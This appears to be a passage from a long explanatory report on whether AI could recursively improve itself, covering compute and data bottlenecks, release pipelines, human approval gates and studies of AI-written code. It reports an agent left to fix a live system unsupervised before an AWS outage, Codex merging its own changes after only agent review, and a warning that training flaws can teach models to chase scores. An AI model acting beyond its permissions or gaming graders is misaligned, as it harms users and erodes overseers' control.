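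They also describe a way to estimate the gain from what companies spend. Older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer suggest that one point on the index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If a company divides its budget sensibly, those extra researchers add to total effort in proportion to AI researchers' share of research spending. At 30% per point, AI researchers would need to account for half of all research spending before one point added 15% to total effort. At 15% per point, they would need to account for all of it. Experiments also cost money, so at the low end even a company with no human researchers would fall short of a 15% gain.

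No AI company publishes what it spends on running AI researchers, and the trade-off figures combine two separate studies of different tasks and older models. This method is therefore mostly useful for showing what data would help.

### METR's doubling

In its assessment of Anthropic, published seven weeks after the calibration, METR found that the pace of improvement had doubled. This is better evidence than a staff survey and makes a strong loop more likely, but it does not show that the loop has passed the threshold.

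One reason is that Anthropic's labour and compute were still growing, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if it doesn't depend on such growth. METR did not observe a company with fixed labour and compute, and there is no such company at the frontier.

A loop well below the threshold can also double the pace of progress. Suppose the product of the three terms is one half. A 1% improvement from outside inputs then leads to another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If outside inputs grow steadily, capability would eventually grow twice as fast as it would without the loop, and stay at that rate. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56, and progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. METR's result is therefore close to what the September calibration predicts for a loop that fades.

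The match deserves only limited weight. The effect takes several rounds to build up, so a company that doubles its pace within a year may have a loop strength above one half. Cotra's guess of a tenfold uplift also suggests a stronger loop. The guess refers to October, when Anthropic had newer models, so the gain was probably spread over more than the 16 points in the table. But if much of it came with the latest few points, the current gain per point could already be above 15%.

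The two cases would differ in whether the pace keeps rising. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Such compounding is essentially the elasticity condition, and METR's data do not yet show whether it holds.

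Revenue could also strengthen the loop. Better AI models earn more money, which pays for more compute and data, which help produce better ones. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a fuller version of their model, where it can push a loop past the threshold even when algorithmic feedback alone would not. They left it out of the calibration because it works more slowly.

### Narrow and broad capability

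The calibration treats capability as one number, but an AI system can improve much faster at some things than at others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, useful for improving algorithms, from broad capability, useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. In principle, a company's models could keep improving at making training cheaper but improve only slowly at managing a factory or treating patients.

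The researchers expect a narrow acceleration to extend beyond AI research to other tasks where results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, and it could still have large effects on the economy. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so the doubling it measured at Anthropic may partly reflect a narrow acceleration.

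For broad capability to accelerate as well, better algorithms must keep improving it. The paper's condition for this has an extra term, which measures how the benefit to broad capability changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency is accelerating. If each 1% rise in efficiency makes further rises 0.3% less useful for broad capability, the total for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. AI research would then speed up while progress on everything else slowed down. This could happen if ordinary scaling were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but other kinds of work needed data that was hard to get.

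The division is less clear in practice, because AI research needs skills that are hard to check, such as choosing problems. If major advances depend on such judgement, a narrow loop would mostly produce further narrow improvements. It might raise benchmark scores for a while without leading to, say, a model that learns quickly in an unfamiliar setting.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider the opposite possibility, that a system optimized only for benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and keep updating their weights while in use. This could quickly spread the gains to work that AI had been bad at.

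### Why a spurt can end

Even if the elasticities add up to more than one today, their sum may not stay above one. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", periods when AI rapidly improves one part of the process until something else limits progress.

Suppose training has two necessary stages, each costing $50 million, and AI can improve only the second. At first, a 1% cut in the cost of that stage cuts the total by 0.5%. Once AI has made the stage ten times cheaper, the total has fallen from $100 million to $55 million, and another 1% cut in the stage's cost reduces the total by only about 0.09%. Even if the second stage became free, the total would still be $50 million. AI could keep finding improvements at an accelerating rate, but they would barely reduce the total until it also learned to improve the first stage.

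The improved part can be a small share of the whole. AlphaEvolve, for example, made one routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The routine must have taken up only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version could save no more than that.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches a natural limit. If a routine already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much further. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where a proper test takes far more resources. If so, early gains may be a poor guide to how long the acceleration will last.

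Some direct evidence suggests that agents quickly exhaust the easy improvements. In July 2026, researchers at METR compared what agents and people cost when speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. From interviews with contributors, they estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while spending on people kept producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agent to an apple picker who soon takes all the fruit within reach. The agent's results come from a single run, and a more capable model might find improvements that this one could not. In that case, progress could continue in spurts, each starting with a new model.

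## Could compute, data or training time hold the loop back?

A shortage of compute for experiments could stop the loop soon after it started, but nobody knows whether it would. Two researchers tried to measure this and got opposite answers from the same data. Long training runs, slow tests and shortages of chips or power would mostly slow the loop. A lack of data would matter most for work whose results a program can't check.

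### A thousand more researchers on the same chips

Suppose a company's 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips, so each has 100 for experiments. The company hires another 1,000 researchers but buys no chips, which leaves 50 each. If only a large experiment can tell a good idea from a bad one, the newcomers add almost nothing, because the company can't run any more large experiments than before. Economists would call its researchers and chips complements. But the newcomers might design better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts, or work out on paper that an idea will fail. If that work could replace much of the computing, researchers and chips would be substitutes.

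AI researchers make the shortage worse in one respect. They run on chips themselves, so each one leaves fewer for experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, puts a number on this, as it did for coding and other work in Kwa's analysis. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. A standard formula then gives total research effort *F* from compute *K* and labour *L*:

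*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of compute. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows and compute stays fixed, if both have equal weight and effort starts at 1.

| Rise in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
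| 10,000-fold | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a loop that runs on software alone, with a fixed number of chips and AI that can fully replace human researchers. Take the earlier example in which the Jones elasticity is 0.5 and a 1% rise in research effort brings 0.7% more improvements:

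- If σ is above 1, labour can eventually stand in for compute, so the two numbers add up to 1.2. Progress keeps accelerating.
- If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only according to its weight. With a weight of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, the total is 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.7, or about 0.89. Progress fades.
- If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and the Jones elasticity would have to exceed 1 without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of people could then have produced an explosion on their own.

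These conditions describe the loop's long-run outcome, but it could make a lot of progress before then. With equal weights, the ceiling on research effort is twice the starting level when σ is 0.5, 16 times when it is 0.8, and 512 times when it is 0.9. A loop with σ at 0.9 would still fade, perhaps after changing AI a great deal.

### Opposite answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company for one year.

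Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

But experiments also grew, because companies wanted to test ideas on models close in size to their latest ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that extra staff were a poor substitute for experiments. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate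 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

The answer depends on whether researchers need a certain amount of computation or a certain number of experiments near the frontier. The data can't settle this, partly because companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which 90% of R&D compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Holding the ratio constant also meant assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make their second estimate badly wrong.

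Their more optimistic estimate is also fragile, so neither version deserves much confidence. The optimistic estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

### Getting more research from the same chips

A company short of compute could run smaller experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, the company could test a thousand times as many ideas. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether the loop sustains itself. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

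Choosing experiments better would also save compute. So far, AI is much better at writing and running experiments than at deciding which ones are worth running. Running more experiments increases the demand for chips, so early automation may make the shortage worse. If AI later develops better research judgement than people, the same chips could produce much more progress.

Greater efficiency would also let the same chips run more AI researchers, as in Eth and Davidson's simplest case. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better technology also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, and the extra AI researchers would have little effect without enough experiments.

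Better training methods also reduce the compute that the experiments need. If a method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, researchers can train twice as many models at that level. This helps as long as they can still learn from such models. If they need to experiment near the frontier, the gain disappears, because the company uses the same method to make its frontier models more capable.

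### Did past gains depend on growing compute?

Researchers found nearly all of today's algorithms while compute was growing quickly, so their past success may be a poor guide to what a loop with fixed chips could find. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much that growth mattered. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of that gain.

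Researchers removed the improvements from a small, modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer design, made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. Adding published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better data, still left the total efficiency gain below 100-fold.

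Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. Within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold. It would reach 352-fold if that trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data added another factor of 3.7, and this also helps more in large runs. In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

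On this account, much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas was two ideas used at ever larger scale. The result also weakens the case for small experiments, because an idea that looks useless in a small run might be valuable in a large one. A company short of compute might therefore never discover that the idea works.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it comes from extending a trend far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had only 29 million weights. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

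Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason for the pattern. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that work well in large runs. If their compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

Some evidence suggests that training has become more efficient at a fixed scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with public methods and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, tiny by frontier standards, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year. That is substantial, though slower than most estimates for frontier models. The tests were fairly easy benchmarks.

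Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the problem is real but thinks it is probably small. Its size depends on how companies measure progress. Davidson, who estimated the return to research, *r*, with Eth, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient at the 2026 scale, but they would be only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale.

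The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. Comparing new methods with those of ten years ago would exaggerate the gain much more. Even so, in Davidson's example, the correction would lower *r* by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.4 would fall to just under 1.1, and one of 1.2 to about 0.9, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

### Smaller training runs, but no less need for chips

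In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. Outsiders had often assumed more. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, cites an article from about the same time by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who wrote that most of the recent gains in capability have come from algorithmic progress. If AI research keeps becoming more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

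But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. Both statements can be true if finding a better algorithm takes far more compute than using it once. OpenAI's reported 90% share for experiments is consistent with this.

McCandlish's disclosure is therefore good evidence that progress doesn't always need much larger final runs, but not that Anthropic could have found the same algorithms with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic also has a stake in the subject, since it has campaigned to lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations for applying safety rules to large developers.

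Growing research compute may also explain part of Anthropic's recent acceleration, about 80% of which METR attributed to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Greenblatt's formula roughly explains why. If labour and compute grow in step, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. One could still credit AI with the rest of the 80%, because its help made the extra compute worth buying, but a loop with fixed chips would not have that extra compute.

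### Training runs, tests and factories

Some steps take time no matter how fast the researchers think. Suppose each generation of models takes six months of research followed by a three-month training run. If AI did all the research instantly, a generation would still take three months, so the loop could run at most three times as fast.

The length of a training run limits the pace of the loop, but a company could shorten the run. If training became ten times as efficient, a model that took 90 days to train could be trained in nine. But the company would then forgo the better model it could have trained in 90 days. It can also improve an existing model through reinforcement learning or a better scaffold, without repeating pretraining.

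Tests of long projects are harder to shorten. An AI system may write code much faster than a person, but its experiments can still run only as fast as the chips allow. To learn whether a model can manage a project that includes a month of training runs, testers have to wait about a month. Running more tests in parallel makes the result more reliable but doesn't produce it sooner. A loop could rely on shorter tests instead, but it might then keep changes that fail in longer projects.

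Over a span of years, chips and power limit how fast compute can grow. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that over the past decade, hardware improvements raised compute per dollar about 1.5-fold a year, while investment in compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. If investment levelled off, compute might eventually grow only 1.5-fold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then get about 20% faster each year, compared with about 60% when compute triples annually.

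AI can help design better chips, as AlphaEvolve does at Google, but people still have to build the factories, power plants and grid connections, which often takes years. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. These delays and cancellations would not directly stop a loop that runs on software alone, because it uses existing chips. They would matter if the loop started to fade and the company needed more compute to keep it going.

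### Where more data can come from

Better data is a large part of what people usually call algorithmic progress, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term something of a misnomer. In Patel and Han's experiments, data contributed much more than changes to the models. This could favor the loop, since AI can help select and clean data. But Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining data is probably a one-time gain, because the junk can only be removed once.

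They expect data for later training to be easier to expand. Much of it comes from reinforcement-learning environments, sets of tasks with automatic graders. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* described a shortage of useful environments as the main limit on reinforcement learning, but said companies were quickly reducing it. By December 2026, Anthropic was running thousands of these environments, according to 机器之心. AI could help build more, and *From AGI to ASI* suggests models could overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

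Like the self-training methods that Chen and colleagues surveyed, this works best where a program can check the answer. More environments also mean more graders that might contain mistakes, and Kaplan warns that intensive training can turn a single flaw into a habit of chasing scores. In subjects such as medicine, some of the most useful data comes from watching what happens to real patients, and faster thinking does little to speed that up.

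Generating synthetic data also takes compute, and grading it may take more. A company that solves its data shortage this way has less compute left for experiments.

### Which limits would stop the loop?

Experiment compute is the most serious near-term limit because it could take effect within months of a large increase in AI labour. If σ is well below 1, the loop would level off after a modest speed-up, but if σ is only slightly below 1, the loop could run for a long time before anyone noticed a ceiling. Most of the other limits would slow the loop without stopping it. The timescales below are rough judgements.

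| Limit | Effect on a loop with fixed chips | When it would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Stops it early if σ is well below 1; otherwise slows it | Within months of a large rise in AI labour |
| Algorithms that need larger runs | Slows it, and could stop it if nobody finds good methods for smaller runs | Over the first few generations of models |
| Length of training runs | Slows it, though efficiency gains can shorten the runs | Weeks or months in each generation |
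| Long evaluations | Slows it, or lets more bad changes through | Days to months in each generation |
| Data for checkable work | Slows it while AI systems and people build new environments | Months |
| Data for other work | Could stop broad progress while coding and mathematics keep improving | Months to years |
| Chip manufacture and power | Doesn't stop it directly, but delays any rescue through extra compute | Years |

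## How does code go live, and where do people still have to approve it?

A code change can go live without anyone approving it, and some software teams release every change this way. Building a new AI model involves several other decisions, from starting a training run to releasing the model. AI now does part of the checking for some of these decisions, but at OpenAI, for example, people still decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

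### From a proposed change to a running system

Suppose an AI agent rewrites part of a web service to make it answer requests faster. A typical release pipeline has seven steps:

1. The agent submits a pull request, a proposal that shows exactly which lines would change.
2. An automated system builds the program from the new code and runs a set of tests.
3. A reviewer, traditionally another engineer, reads the change and either approves it or asks for corrections.
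4. The change merges into the main branch, the shared copy of the code that later work builds on.
5. Software installs the new version on a small share of the machines, which engineers call the canary.
6. Monitoring software compares the canary's errors and response times with those of machines still running the old version.
7. If the results are similar, the new version spreads to the other machines. If they are much worse, the pipeline restores the old version or alerts an engineer.

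The canary is there because tests don't catch everything. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that would fail 20% of all requests if it went to every machine at once. If it first went to a canary with 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests would fail before the pipeline reversed the change.

A canary has to run long enough to reveal faults, which limits how often a service can change. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, so a service with 20 releases a day could give each one at most 72 minutes. With eight times as many releases, each would get at most nine minutes, which could miss some faults that appear only under heavy traffic. The team could instead put more changes into each release, but a faulty change would then be harder to find and undo.

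Monitoring also catches only the problems it measures. A crash shows up quickly, but a bug that slightly corrupts an experiment's data may raise no errors.

### Continuous delivery and continuous deployment

In continuous delivery, the software is always ready for release, but a person decides when to release it. In continuous deployment, every change that gets through the pipeline goes live automatically. *Continuous Delivery* (2013), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, notes that people sometimes confuse the two. A team must be capable of continuous delivery before it can do continuous deployment.

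The word "deployment" causes some of the confusion. Humble (2010), in *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment*, points out that a team can continuously deploy to a test environment that no customer uses. Continuous deployment is distinctive because the changes go to real users.

In *Remove manual approvals to practice continuous deployment*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how to deploy code without a person approving each release. AWS says that full automation reduces errors and speeds up releases, but classes the practice as optional. Its pipeline starts when a change merges into the main branch, so a company could practise continuous deployment and still require an engineer to read every change before the merge. To remove people from the process entirely, the company would have to automate that review too.

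### Five kinds of deployment at an AI company

At an AI company, "deployment" can mean any of five events, and approval for one doesn't imply approval for the others. The table lists typical checks rather than any one company's rules.

| Event | What a human gate checks | What automating it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Merging research code | Whether the code is correct and secure, and whether experiments that use it will give valid results | Tests and an AI reviewer with the authority to approve a merge |
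| Updating an agent's scaffold | Whether new prompts, tools or permissions make the agent less reliable or give it too much access | A trustworthy test of the agent, and permission for a system to install the new version |
| Launching a training run | Whether earlier experiments justify the cost, and whether the data and settings are right | Permission to start jobs, a compute budget and rules for stopping a bad run |
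| Giving a new model internal access | Whether the model is safe to use with the company's code, data and computers | Safety tests with fixed pass marks, and software that moves the company's agents to the new model |
| Releasing a model to the public | Whether the model is safe enough, its safeguards work and the company can handle the demand | The same kind of tests for public use, and a system with the authority to open access |

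Changes to code or a scaffold are the most like ordinary software changes, because a company can usually restore the old version within minutes. Stopping a training run doesn't recover the compute it has already used. A company can withdraw a model from its staff, but it can't undo everything the model did while it had access. If the company publishes the weights, it can't recall them.

Anthropic says that an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to research code for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Engineers still direct and review much of the work. Anthropic does not specify in that account which changes also need a person's approval.

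The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a research system can install changes to its own scaffold without a person approving each one. Commercial practice is less clear. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), engineers describe using Codex, the company's coding agent, to adapt the scaffold for the new model and to find bugs in how the scaffold presented information to the model. The announcement doesn't say who approved the resulting changes.

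OpenAI has largely automated the training of experimental models, but a full-size run can take a large share of a company's chips for months. An agent that can start a five-minute run may therefore not have permission to start a full-size one.

Internal access comes before public release and gets less public attention. OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training and support the deployment of later versions. Anthropic's chart of how much code its staff produce marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. Both models were therefore useful inside their companies before outsiders could use them, but neither account explains what approval internal use required.

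OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" capability for cybersecurity under its safety policy, was more visible. The company made the model available to paying ChatGPT users but delayed access through its programming interface while it worked on providing that access safely. It also set up automatic checks that could send risky requests to an older model. Software thus decided which model would handle individual requests, within a release plan that the company had chosen.

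### What GPT-5.3-Codex did for its own launch

In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Its team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

Researchers used Codex to monitor the training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes. Codex also built applications that helped them compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier models. During early testing, a researcher wanted to know whether the new model got more done each time it responded. The model wrote simple programs that searched the session logs for signs such as clarifying questions and user complaints, and then reported the results.

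The examples of GPT-5.3-Codex "managing its own deployment" describe operating the service. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell, and helped keep response times steady. This is a real transfer of work to AI, and mistakes could cause an outage, but it is very different from deciding when to release the model or whether it is safe to release.

The announcement was also for a product launch, and it doesn't measure how much time the model saved. It is good evidence that OpenAI used AI at many points in the process, but weak evidence of how much faster the process became.

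### Human review as a bottleneck

As AI produces more code, people have more to check. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and explains this by Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining parts of a process limit its overall speed. If an engineer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it, writing the change instantly would make the process at most five times as fast.

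The wait can even get longer. Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, uses a formula known as Little's law:

average time to finish a change = changes in progress / changes finished per week

A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes an average of two weeks to complete each one. If AI raises the number in progress to 40 but the team still finishes 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks.

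The newsletter Confident Commit analyzed more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026. Its publisher, CircleCI, sells software for building and testing code. Since the first quarter, activity had risen 40% on branches for unfinished work and 17% on main branches. Main-branch builds were failing less often, but most teams were not delivering much faster. The top 5% of main-branch workflows ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier. A minority of teams therefore seem to be handling the extra work much better than the rest.

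These figures don't separate review delays from testing or other delays. But teams in research by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also described pressure on reviews, according to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### How much does an AI reviewer catch?

Anthropic tested its Claude reviewer on the changes behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that automatically reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs before they reached users. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs.

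In the test, the AI reviewer missed about two-thirds of the bugs that had got past the existing checks. The test also doesn't measure what would happen if AI replaced human reviewers. If the existing checks stopped 90 of every 100 serious bugs, for example, the AI reviewer would catch about three of the ten that got through, but we couldn't tell how many of the other 90 it would catch on its own. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that raises many false alarms could take up a lot of engineers' time.

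The growing volume of code matters too. If engineers merge eight times as much code with the same number of bugs per line, and an AI reviewer removes a third of the bugs that would have reached users, more than five times as many bugs will reach users as before. Assuming the same bug rate would be reasonable if Claude's code is now about as good as that of Anthropic's engineers, as Anthropic thinks it is. Better tests or a better reviewer could reduce the number of bugs that reach users.

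Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes its engineers missed, so the test probably measured Claude mostly on code written by people. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and it may miss its own mistakes when it reviews that code, as models do when they grade their own work.

Bugs in research code are also harder to count. Users notice at once if the chat service stops working, but if a bug makes a poor training method look good, the company may adopt the method without ever recording an incident.

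### Does AI-written code fail more often?

The available studies mostly suggest that AI makes software delivery somewhat less stable, but their estimates of the effect's size differ. Few of them cover AI approving its own code.

The best-known survey comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) report on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90% of whom used AI at work. Greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable delivery. The year before, it had not been associated with faster delivery. They suggest that a larger volume of changes overwhelms teams with weak testing or slow feedback.

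RedMonk (2025) explains that the survey estimates the difference between two people who have the same traits, working environment and processes, but one uses AI more. This kind of statistical adjustment can't rule out other causes, and the results rely on people's reports about their own teams. The effects are also modest, and Google (2025) plots them on a scale that runs up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

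Studies of actual code changes don't rely on self-reports. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked at whether merged pull requests in popular open-source projects needed a fix within 30 days. They searched for later fixes to the same files, then used an AI judge to decide whether each one repaired the original change. When a person checked a sample, the judge had been right about 90% of the fixes it identified.

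Over the same period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reached a more favourable result with data from the same public collection. The study estimated how often developers undid a change within 90 days:

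| Author of the change | Share undone |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the differences for Codex and Devin were statistically significant. Kraishan counted a change as undone if a later commit to the file it edited most had a message that looked like a reversal, but that commit might have reversed something else in the file. The Codex sample also included many projects with no human changes in the comparison, so Codex may have looked better partly because it worked on different projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison within projects is stronger evidence on whether agents make more mistakes than people.

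In both studies, people chose which tasks to give to agents, and those tasks may have been easier or harder than the ones they kept for themselves. The data also end in July 2025, so the agents were much weaker than today's.

Duma and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. A developer who gives an agent a task may check the result without leaving a review, so people may have read some of these pull requests. The figure doesn't show whether changes without a recorded review failed more often.

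Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which includes the company's own data for 2026, reports much larger effects. It associates AI with a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request and a 441% rise in median review time. Bugs per developer rose 54%, while tasks completed per developer rose 33.7%. Faros sells tools for measuring software teams, so it has an interest in showing that they need closer measurement. The figures justify further investigation but are not a reliable estimate of how much damage AI causes.

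Companies can respond to the extra code changes by strengthening their deployment pipelines. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify expanded its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse changes as AI increased the number of merges.

### The disputed outages at Amazon

In early March 2026, more than 22,000 people reported problems with Amazon's website and shopping app. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document linked a series of incidents partly to AI-assisted changes. The newspaper also reported that Amazon planned to require senior engineers to approve such changes by less experienced colleagues. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and someone had deleted its reference to AI before staff were due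 to discuss it.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that AI-written code caused none of them, and that the company introduced no new approval requirement. In the incident involving the tool, Amazon says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If that account is right, having a person in charge did not prevent the mistake, because the person relied on the tool's advice.

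An earlier incident involved an agent with more freedom. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* repeats a Financial Times report that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. According to GeekWire, Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption to one service in one region but blamed a person's mistake in setting access permissions. Both explanations could be true, since an agent working unsupervised can change a live system only if its permissions allow it.

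## Does automated deployment remove the human bottleneck?

Automated deployment removes the wait for someone to approve a change, but probably not the human bottlenecks that matter most for building better models. People still decide what to work on and how to divide the compute, and a new model still needs a training run. The main exception is an agent's scaffold, which a company can update without training a model.

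### The argument and who makes it

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can write the improvements.
2. Human approval is what still limits the pace.
3. Automated deployment removes that approval.
4. So improvements will compound at machine speed.

People rarely make the whole argument in one place. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O’Shei (2026) disputes the belief that models will soon remove "the human speed limit" by automating model design. Salvaggio (2026), also a sceptic, observes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people now connect RSI with AI's growing capacity to produce code without human supervision.

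The best support for the argument comes from companies that have run short of reviewers. Anthropic expects that once Claude writes code as well as its engineers do, they will stop writing code and only review Claude's. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, their reviews will limit AI development as a whole.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team built a software product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. ("Harness" is another word for a scaffold.) In five months, the team merged about 1,500 pull requests and accumulated roughly a million lines of code. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

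Each engineer was responsible for about 3.5 pull requests a day, and people could not check them all. ZenML, a software vendor, reports in its summary of an OpenAI talk that human review became the main bottleneck and led to merge conflicts, which happen when two changes alter the same code. The longer a change waits, the more likely it is that another change has altered the code around it.

The team therefore made human review optional. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve. It then often merges the change itself. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can check, it is better to fix mistakes afterwards than to wait.

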